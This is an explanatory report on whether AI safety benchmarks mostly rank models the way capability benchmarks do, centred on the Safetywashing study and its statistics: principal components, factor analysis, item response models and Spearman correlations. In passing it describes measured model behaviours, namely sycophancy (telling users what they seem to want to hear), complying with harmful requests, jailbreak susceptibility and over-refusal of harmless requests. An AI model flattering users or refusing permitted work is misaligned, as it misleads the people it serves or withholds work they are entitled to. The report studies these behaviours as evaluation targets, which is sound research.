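# Measuring how strongly AI safety benchmarks track general model capability

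## Why safety scores are compared with capability scores

A safety benchmark is a standardised test whose authors present it as a measure of some safety property of an AI model, such as truthfulness, lack of bias or refusal of harmful requests. A capability benchmark tests what a model can do, such as answering exam questions, reasoning about a short text or solving a mathematics problem. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have run the same models through both kinds of test and checked how similarly the two rank them. They suspect that some safety benchmarks rank models almost exactly as capability benchmarks do. If so, a developer can raise a safety score just by building a more capable model, and outsiders learn very little about safety from the higher score.

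The best-known study of this kind is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation.

### Benchmarks and the models under test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, so one dataset can give rise to two benchmarks. For example, BBQ, a set of questions about members of different social groups, has both an accuracy score and a bias score, and a model can rank differently on the two.

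A test's format doesn't determine whether it is a capability benchmark or a safety benchmark. Desai and colleagues ran both MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from chemistry to law, and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions are designed to draw out common human misconceptions. They told the models to answer both with a letter from A to D. TruthfulQA counts as a safety benchmark because it was built to catch falsehoods. Some safety benchmarks do have a different format. HarmBench, for instance, consists of 410 behaviours that break laws or norms, and a model's score depends on how often it goes along with them.

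Researchers can even label the same benchmark differently. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Because the questions are so hard, its creators suggested using them in experiments on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot fully check themselves. Ren and colleagues therefore examined GPQA among the safety benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used the same questions simply to measure knowledge. The doubt here is about what social scientists call construct validity, which is how far a test measures the concept its creators say it measures. Social scientists also use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names, and Ren and colleagues suspect that some areas of safety research are examples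 of it.

Developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then tune the base model on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its own replies to produce a chat model, which follows instructions. Some add refusal training, so that the model declines harmful requests, or adversarial training, so that it resists attempts to trick it. Together, these choices make up the model's training recipe. Refusal comes largely from the later stages, so a base model that hasn't been taught to refuse will probably do badly on a refusal test, however large it is. Ren and colleagues analysed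 27 base models and 26 chat models separately.

Developers usually release several sizes of a model together. These sizes belong to a model family, a set of models from one developer and series that share data, architecture and training methods. The Qwen1.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes chat models with half a billion to 110 billion parameters. The models over which researchers compute a comparison form the model panel. Qwen1.5 supplied eight of the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' panel, and because those eight have so much in common, they are not eight independent observations.

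Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Where no public figure exists, Ren and colleagues estimate it with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

A token is a word or a piece of one. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Compute is a rough measure of a model's scale, and it is useful here because it doesn't depend on test scores.

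### What it means to rank models alike

Suppose a researcher gives four chat models of increasing size a mathematics exam, and each model scores higher than the next smaller one. The researcher then gives the same models two safety tests. The first, ETHICS, measures how well a model recognises everyday moral norms, for example by having it judge whether an action is wrong. The second measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer, and is scored so that a higher number means less sycophancy.

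The four models will probably rank in much the same order on ETHICS as on the mathematics exam. Their order on the sycophancy test will probably be quite different, and the largest model may well do worst. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger panel of models.

Two tests rank models alike when a model's place in one ranking is a good guide to its place in the other. ETHICS and the mathematics exam do so even though ETHICS is about morals, probably because most of its questions have an expected answer, and a model that reads and reasons better will find it more often. Flattery is more of a habit, and a more capable model may be better at working out what the user wants to hear. Comparing ranks ignores the size of the gaps between models, which is convenient because benchmark scores come in unrelated units, such as a percentage of correct answers, a share of failed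 attacks, or a rating computed from users' votes.

Safety tests can also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on several tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last on a score from R-Judge, in which the model reads records of agents at work and judges whether they are unsafe. It recognised almost none of the harmless records as harmless. Neither placing is a mistake, since the two tests measure different behaviour, but buyers would get very different ideas of which model is safe depending on which ranking they saw.

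### How a gain in ability passes for a gain in safety

Ren and colleagues observe that in ordinary computing, engineers can fairly easily tell a faster program from a more secure one. With AI models, improvements in capability and safety are harder to tell apart. A more capable model causes fewer random accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone uses it maliciously. A model tuned to give replies that people like also tends to be more capable, because people like competent replies.

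BBQ illustrates the problem. Its ambiguous questions can't be answered from the text. For example, one says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that merely reasons badly, as Desai and colleagues point out. In the disambiguated questions, the text does supply the answer. BBQ includes these as a plain question-answering control, and a model that reads better will do better on them, however biased it is. Ren and colleagues fault Google DeepMind for presenting results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric, citing its report on Gemma, a family of open models.

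Something similar was still happening two years later. Desai and colleagues reviewed eleven commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who wanted to know whether these models had become less biased had to rely heavily on a score that also rises when a model reasons better.

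This can happen without any intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues think part of the cause is sociological, because work by a well-known safety team tends to be labeled safety research whatever it contains. Companies under public or regulatory pressure also have a motive to report whichever safety scores have risen, and researchers who apply for safety grants have a motive to describe capability work in safety terms.

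### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. Adam Scholl proposed it in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, for the practice of misleadingly presenting AI projects as helpful to alignment (roughly, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Scholl began with an oil company that keeps a two-acre butterfly reserve in California at little cost and spends millions on television advertisements about it. The AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the safest way to general intelligence. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

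Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) turned the idea into a list of corporate tactics, including choosing whichever approach to safety suits the company and conflating safety with other things the public wants from AI. The charge in both posts is about how companies and researchers portray themselves, which is hard to prove. Outsiders can measure an oil company's emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure for the safety of an AI company's work. Without one, people can easily use the accusation to attack anyone who holds a different view of safety.

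In the comments under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety and later became the senior author of the 2024 paper, proposed the X-Risk Sheet as a remedy. In this questionnaire, researchers explain how a paper reduces existential risk. Another commenter objected that researchers can find some story about how most AI papers help, so requiring one would mostly produce more such stories.

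Ren and colleagues took the term "safetywashing" from Scholl's title and gave it a narrower, testable meaning. They use it for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Under this definition, the company's sincerity matters less than whether the safety score would have risen anyway. The term still has broader uses. *Safety Washing*, a paper on language models in settings such as healthcare and legal services, applies it to any systematic overestimation of a model's safety by current evaluations.

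### The proposal and the steps of the measurement

The 2024 paper contains pages of opposing arguments, each plausible on its own, about whether an area of research is really about safety. One example is adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. Tolerating poison better doesn't make a person more intelligent, so robustness seems separate from capability. But a superintelligent system would surely not fall for trivial tricks, so robustness also seems to come with capability.

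Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are an unreliable way to decide which research counts as safety research, and that researchers should use measurements instead. If scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general capability across many models, the benchmark is open to safetywashing. The team asks designers of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation, and safety researchers to work on problems that larger models do not solve on their own. At least one later paper, *PropensityBench* (2025), makes a similar comparison. It tests models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and compares each model's safety score with its rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

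The measurement in the 2024 paper goes as follows.

1. Choose a model panel and a capability battery, which is a set of capability benchmarks, and run every model on every benchmark in the battery. This gives a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Reduce each row to a single number, the model's capability score. Ren and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most.
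3. Run the same models on the safety benchmark. Where necessary, reverse the metric so that higher means safer; a share of successful attacks, for example, becomes a share of failed ones.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the capability score and the safety metric across the models. This is a number from -1 to +1 that expresses how far two measures put the same models in the same order, and here it is the benchmark's capability correlation.
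5. Repeat the previous step with training compute in place of the capability score, for those models whose compute is known or can be estimated. The result is the compute correlation.

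## Extracting one capability score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is an unreliable measure of ability. A model may score too high because the test questions were in its training data, or too low because the prompt uses an unusual format, and some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys. Kearns (2025) lists such problems in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and argues that combining many benchmarks can reduce their influence. Researchers who do this must then reduce each model's scores to one number.

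### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose a researcher runs m models on b benchmarks and records the results in a table B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j.

A gap of ten points may be ordinary on one benchmark and huge on another. The researcher therefore standardises each column first, by subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing by the column's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean):

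zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − mean of column j) / (standard deviation of column j)

Each column then has a mean of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the variances of the b columns add up to b.

Next, the researcher needs one weight per benchmark, so that model i gets the weighted sum of its standardised results:

sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … (one term for each benchmark)

The first principal component is the set of weights that gives the models' scores s the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit.

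In practice, software finds the weights from the correlation matrix R, a table with b rows and b columns that holds the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. The weights w solve the equation

R w = λ w

for the largest possible number λ. Mathematicians call w an eigenvector of R and λ its eigenvalue. Here λ has a concrete meaning, because it equals the variance of the resulting scores. The component's share of the total variance is therefore λ/b.

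A small invented example shows the whole calculation. Four models take three tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 20 | −1.90 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 10 | −0.63 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 40 | +0.63 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 30 | +1.90 |

Every column has a standard deviation of 11.2. Knowledge correlates at 0.8 with reasoning and at 0.6 with mathematics, while reasoning and mathematics don't correlate with each other at all. The weights come out as 0.71 for knowledge, 0.57 for reasoning and 0.42 for mathematics. Knowledge gets the largest weight because it has the most in common with the other tests. Model A's standardised results are −1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, so its score is

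0.71 × (−1.34) + 0.57 × (−1.34) + 0.42 × (−0.45) = −1.90

The eigenvalue is 2 and there are three tests, so the component captures two thirds of the variance. Model C ranks above model B, even though B scores higher on the reasoning test, because C does better on the other two tests.

Reversing the sign of every weight also solves the equation, so researchers have to choose the sign themselves. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, explicitly chooses it so that a higher score always means a more capable model.

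### The scores of Ren and colleagues' models

Ren and colleagues apply this method to 12 benchmarks, separately for their 26 chat models and 27 base models. (For image classifiers, they instead use accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.) The last two columns below give each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Correlation with score, chat models | Correlation with score, base models |
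|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning about a short text | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a passage | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Winogrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| COPA | The likely cause or effect of an event | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | 0.90 | 0.95 |
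| ARC Challenge | Answers to school science questions | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions in many subjects | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| MATH | Solutions to competition mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic word problems | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| BBH | Solutions to a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 |

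These correlations are high partly because every benchmark in the table is used to calculate the score. MATH is an exception among the chat models, whose ranking on competition mathematics matches their ranking on the overall score only moderately.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B has the highest score among the chat models, 4.85, just ahead of Meta's Llama-3 70B at 4.58. The smallest Qwen1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, has the lowest, −7.56. Zero is the panel average, so a negative score only means that a model is weaker than that average, and adding or removing a model would change every score. Scores from the chat and base runs aren't comparable, so Llama-3 8B's higher score among the chat models (1.10) than among the base models (0.43) doesn't show that chat tuning made it more capable.

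The score clearly reflects more than model size. Qwen1.5-72B Chat scores 0.76, below both Qwen1.5-32B Chat (0.93) and Llama-3 8B, which has a ninth as many parameters. In the base run, the 72B Qwen model scores 2.14, narrowly ahead of the 32B model (1.91) and well ahead of Llama-3 8B (0.43). Something in the 72B model's chat tuning, or in how the tuned model handles the format of these tests, probably lowered its score. Ren and colleagues don't discuss this case, though they do attribute differences between the two runs to fine-tuning.

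The paper describes the calculation in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the component is extracted from standardised raw scores, but the appendix mentions computing a matrix of Spearman correlations first. These methods can give different results because ordinary (Pearson) correlations, unlike Spearman correlations, depend on the size of the gaps between models. Judging from the published numbers, the scores seem to come from applying weights from the Spearman matrix to standardised raw scores. Using ordinary correlations throughout would give the 26 chat scores a variance of 8.5, which is the reported 70.8% of 12, but their actual variance is about 9. The difference probably matters little for the later steps, since the weights would be similar either way, but it matters for reproducing the scores exactly.

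### What "70.8% of the variance" means

Ren and colleagues report that the first component captures 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The chat figure measures how closely scores on the specific 12 benchmarks vary together across the 26 models tested. It does not mean that general capability accounts for 70.8% of what a chat model can do.

The share equals the mean of the squared correlations between the capability score and each benchmark. Squaring the correlations in the table above and averaging them gives 69% for the chat column and 77% for the base column. These averages differ slightly from the actual shares because the table holds rank correlations. The squared correlation is about 80% for MedQA but only 38% for MATH, so the single score describes some benchmarks far better than others.

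The share also follows almost entirely from the average correlation between benchmarks. Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at the same value r. Each row of the correlation matrix then contains a single 1 and b − 1 copies of r. With equal weights every row gives the same sum, 1 + (b − 1)r, so equal weights solve the equation and λ is that sum. The share of the first component is

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

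For chat models, Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%. Equal weights capture exactly this share of the variance even when correlations vary from pair to pair, provided r is their average. The first principal component captures at least as much, and here it captured 70.8%. A plain average of the 12 standardised results would therefore have served nearly as well as principal component analysis, and the 70.8% adds little information beyond the mean correlation.

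Shares from different studies are also hard to compare, because the formula gives shorter batteries a higher share even when the benchmarks are equally related. With r at 0.675, two benchmarks would give a share of 84% and 100 benchmarks would give 68%, so the shorter battery would look more one-dimensional.

Some of the other 29.2% of the variance may be luck or quirks of format, and some may be real ability that only one or two benchmarks measure. The spread of scores also depends heavily on which models are in the panel. A quarter of the variance in the published chat scores comes from one model, the tiny Qwen, which scored −7.56.

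### Why positive correlations do not prove a single cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explains this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first principal component of a set of tests. Psychological g is a real capacity that causes people to do well on all of them. Positive correlations establish only psychometric g.

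Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory is the classic demonstration that test scores can correlate strongly without any general ability. Suppose 100 small skills vary independently across test-takers, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 49 skills, so their scores correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The first component of twelve such tests would explain 72.5% of the variance, close to what Ren and colleagues found for chat models. In another explanation, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow.

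Language models' scores could also be correlated for reasons that have no close human counterpart. Krakauer points out that most models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so shared data could produce the correlation. Models released years apart also differ on every test at once because the later ones are better. Kearns stresses model size. Larger models are known to do better on most benchmarks, so a "general capability" extracted from benchmark scores may largely reflect the number of parameters.

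In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues describe capability as a "latent upstream factor" that safety benchmarks may be measuring. This is a causal claim, and principal component analysis can't support it. The method does give a sensible summary of how well each model does across the benchmarks, and the later steps need only a ranking based on that summary, whether or not the causal claim is true.

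### Factor analysis and the number of dimensions

Social scientists usually reach for factor analysis here rather than principal components. A factor model assumes that each test result is a mixture of a few hidden abilities, plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

x = L f + e

Here x is a model's row of results, f holds its levels of the hidden factors, L holds the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), and e holds the errors. Kearns shows that principal component analysis is almost the same model with e set to zero, so it treats everything in the scores as shared information. If one benchmark requires an odd answer format and some models fail because of it, a principal component will count part of that failure as lower capability, while a factor model can assign that part to e. Zhu prefers factor analysis for the same reason.

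Principal component analysis and factor analysis often report percentages with different denominators, which causes a lot of confusion. Principal component analysis reports a share of the total variance. Factor analysts often report a share of the common variance, the part that the extracted factors explain together. With a single factor that share is 100% by definition, so it is informative only when the analyst has extracted several.

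Researchers usually decide how many components to extract by parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. They generate tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, compute their eigenvalues, and keep only the real components whose eigenvalues are clearly larger than the random ones. The random tables show how much spurious structure arises by chance, especially in small samples.

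Zhu's data, for example, cover 96 configurations of recent models (the same model under two reasoning settings counts as two) on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The first eigenvalue is 9.53, while 95% of the random tables had a first eigenvalue below 1.79. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis therefore keeps only one dimension.

The number of components to keep can depend on the rule used. The Kaiser rule, a common shortcut, keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. On Zhu's data, it gives the same number as parallel analysis, but the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters, selects four factors.

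### Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Ren and colleagues had all these scores because they ran the models themselves. Most of them are missing from published results, since developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, copes with this. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

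p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the difficulty of the question, α says how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. On a question with four options c is 0.25, so someone whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 62.5% chance. The important feature is that ability and difficulty sit on the same scale. Two students who never sat the same exam become comparable if other students took both.

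Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, carry the idea over from single questions to whole benchmarks. They model the score of an AI model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If the slope α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 88% and a model one unit below gets 12%. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have had 6,802 cells, so about four fifths of them were empty. Because anyone could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing the predictions, they pinned it down by giving one benchmark, Winogrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

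The resulting capability scores include 1.40 for Claude 2.0, 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They also predict the length of software task that a model can complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it, although this measure was not in the data used to compute them. A straight-line fit on these scores accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length (R² = 0.85), compared with 75% for a fit on GPQA scores alone.

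The research group Epoch AI uses this method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index. It scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Each update refits everything together, so a model's score can change slightly even when nobody has tested it again. Some benchmark results come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, and Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model may also get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

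Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture what a model can do, but they assumed one could, to see how well the simplest approach would work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

### Whether one dimension is enough

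Kearns summarises two studies central to this dispute. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor by social science standards, as they expected with so few models, and comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into psychologists' categories of human ability but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor on which every test loads heavily, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

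Later work has mostly found a dominant first dimension, sometimes alongside others that also matter. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used factor analysis on leaderboard results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index, and Krakauer applied it to a small set of well-known models.

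| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first dimension | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of common variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% of total variance | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |
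| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of total variance | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the number of benchmarks, because a single score tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are fewer of them. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five benchmarks, and it falls to 77% once Krakauer removes the general improvement of models over time. Epoch AI uses many more benchmarks, so its share should be close to the average correlation between them, which must then be about one half.

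The number of models also affects how many factors parallel analysis keeps. Its random eigenvalues shrink towards 1 as the sample grows, so with thousands of models even a minor factor exceeds them. Kearns kept five factors from 4,395 models, while Zhu, with 96, had to discard any factor with an eigenvalue below about 1.6. Finding only one factor in a small sample may just mean that the sample was too small to reveal a second.

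Epoch AI's second component is a borderline case because it barely clears the random threshold. It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. One reason for caution is that Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases before running the analysis.

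The post uses this finding to weigh two explanations of the dominant first dimension. In a "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness counts slightly in favour of the contingent one, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

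Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is partly an illusion. An ordinary factor analysis of results on 19 BBH tasks yields one factor that tracks model size and accounts for 72% of the common variance. Kearns then builds a model in which size influences the hidden abilities and benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve. In this model, two large factors, with 41% and 36%, replace the dominant one. A third, with 14%, covers much the same tasks as a smaller factor (16%) that the ordinary analysis had already found. Kearns attributes the change to handling size properly, but the S-shaped curve seems to explain it, because a comparison in the thesis that uses the curve without any information about size gives nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Controlling for size does lower the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, but that still leaves a good deal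 in common among models of the same size.

Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation also needs care. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction alone produces a negative average. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves correlations of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting. MATH still correlates with GPQA, and GSM8K with HumanEval, a test of writing code. This hints at one cluster of hard reasoning and another of routine execution, though the sample is only 19 models.

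Zhu also tests whether extra dimensions improve prediction. Zhu hides one benchmark, predicts each model's result on it from the other 11, and repeats this for every benchmark. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, which were Zhu's main interest, a plain average of the other results explains 77% of the variation and three factors explain 81%. This gain is small, and it reverses when Zhu replaces the linear prediction methods with decision-tree methods, which predict less well overall. But the gain also appears on the academic benchmarks, even though parallel analysis had given no reason to keep more than one factor. One number summarizes this battery well but leaves out some usable information.

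A single capability score can miss a lot when a test differs greatly from the benchmarks used to compute it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle about finding the missing picture in a pattern. The results barely correlated with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks (0.09). Yet among the six models with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, the two puzzle tests correlated at 0.87. These samples are very small, but on these figures Raven's matrices would seem quite separate from general capability, even though it isn't a safety test.

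## Correlating a safety metric with the capability score

Once every model has a capability score, the researcher runs the same models on a safety benchmark and compares the two rankings. The sign of the correlation depends on whether higher or lower scores on the safety metric count as safer. The researcher also needs some idea of how high the correlation must be to matter.

### Making higher mean safer

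Some safety metrics rise as a model gets safer, and others fall. TruthfulQA reports the share of correct answers, while tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training) usually report the share of attacks that succeed. Ren and colleagues use the share of failed attacks instead, so that a positive correlation always means more capable models score as safer. For the same reason, they reverse the sign of scores from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful behaviour.

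Reversing a metric changes the sign of its correlation with capability but not the size. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues give a model a lower safety score the more questions it answers correctly, and find a correlation of -0.886 between that score and capability among chat models. Using plain accuracy instead would give +0.886 from the same data. A reader who doesn't know whether a higher score means a safer model could easily draw the opposite conclusion.

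Sometimes it isn't obvious which direction is safer. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal test but fails every test of over-refusal, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Desai and colleagues oriented both kinds of test so that higher scores meant more desirable behaviour, and found that models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The orientation rule can make each metric consistent, but it doesn't determine which of the two should count as safety.

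Ren and colleagues depart from the general procedure only for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They subtract the calibration error from 1 and correlate the result with the model's accuracy on the same questions, so their calibration figures are not strictly capability correlations.

### The Spearman correlation

To calculate a Spearman correlation, the researcher replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. If no models tie, the formula is

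ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 1 for the lowest score, and their safety ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs), so their squares add up to 4, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give -1. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would have filled, and when there are ties the researcher computes an ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks. Without ties, this gives the same answer as the formula.

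Ren and colleagues write their correlations as percentages, so 0.812 appears as 81.2%, which is easy to misread as a share of something. A more intuitive measure is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order. That share is one half when the correlation is zero, because two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs. For a large panel with bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 64% of pairs, 0.675 to about 74% and 0.815 to about 81%.

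*Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of 41 models' mathematical abilities, gives three reasons for preferring Spearman to Pearson correlations that also apply here. We are interested in the order of the models, the relationship between their scores may not be linear, and a few extreme results can distort a Pearson correlation. For example, the tiny Qwen1.5 chat model's extremely low capability score would strongly influence a Pearson correlation, while a Spearman correlation would use only the fact that it ranks last.

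### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues give three reference points for interpreting a capability correlation. Students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low.

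The SAT and ACT figure comes from a 2015 report that Hanover Research wrote for a school district in Michigan. A much larger study found a higher one. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT™ and SAT® I Scores*, reports 0.89 for 103,525 students who took both tests. Dorans also asks how much one score narrows the range of plausible values for the other, using the formula

reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

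A correlation of 0.866 cuts the uncertainty by half. Dorans uses this as a rough minimum for treating scores on two tests as comparable, while admitting that any cut-off is arbitrary. The reduction is 42% at a correlation of 0.815, 26% at 0.675, and only 8% at 0.4. The ACT science test correlates at about 0.75 with each of the other SAT and ACT scores, yet Dorans points out that few people would call it a test of both mathematics and reading. So a safety benchmark with a capability correlation of 0.75 could still measure something distinct. Ren and colleagues don't need the scores to be comparable, though, because a score that only roughly tracks capability can still be misleading evidence of safety.

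The 67.5% yardstick has a different problem. It is the average correlation between two single benchmarks, whereas a capability correlation compares one benchmark with a combination of twelve. Combining benchmarks averages out many of their quirks, so correlations with the combined score tend to be higher. Imagine a thirteenth capability benchmark that correlates at 0.675 with each of the twelve. Its correlation with their average would be

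(12 × 0.675) / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81

Two question-answering tests from outside the battery fit this estimate reasonably well. GPQA has a capability correlation of 0.777, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, has 0.888. A safety benchmark at 0.675 is therefore less closely tied to capability than a typical capability benchmark would be. The fairer reference point is about 0.8, which is close to the SAT and ACT figure that Ren and colleagues cite.

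The average correlation between capability benchmarks also varies across collections. Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. It included pairs with as few as five models in common. It warns that benchmarks with sparse results spread over a long period will show higher correlations, because they mix old and new models.

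Ren and colleagues don't derive the 40% limit, although it lies about two standard deviations below their 67.5% average. In their appendix, they call values of 41.6% and 57.8% moderate. The limit also groups very different results together, since correlations of -67% and 3% both fall below it. All these cut-offs are conventions rather than statistical tests, and a confidence interval for a panel of 26 models could easily cross one.

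### The compute correlation

The compute correlation repeats the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score. A rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × training tokens × parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two for processing the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for working out how to adjust the parameters.

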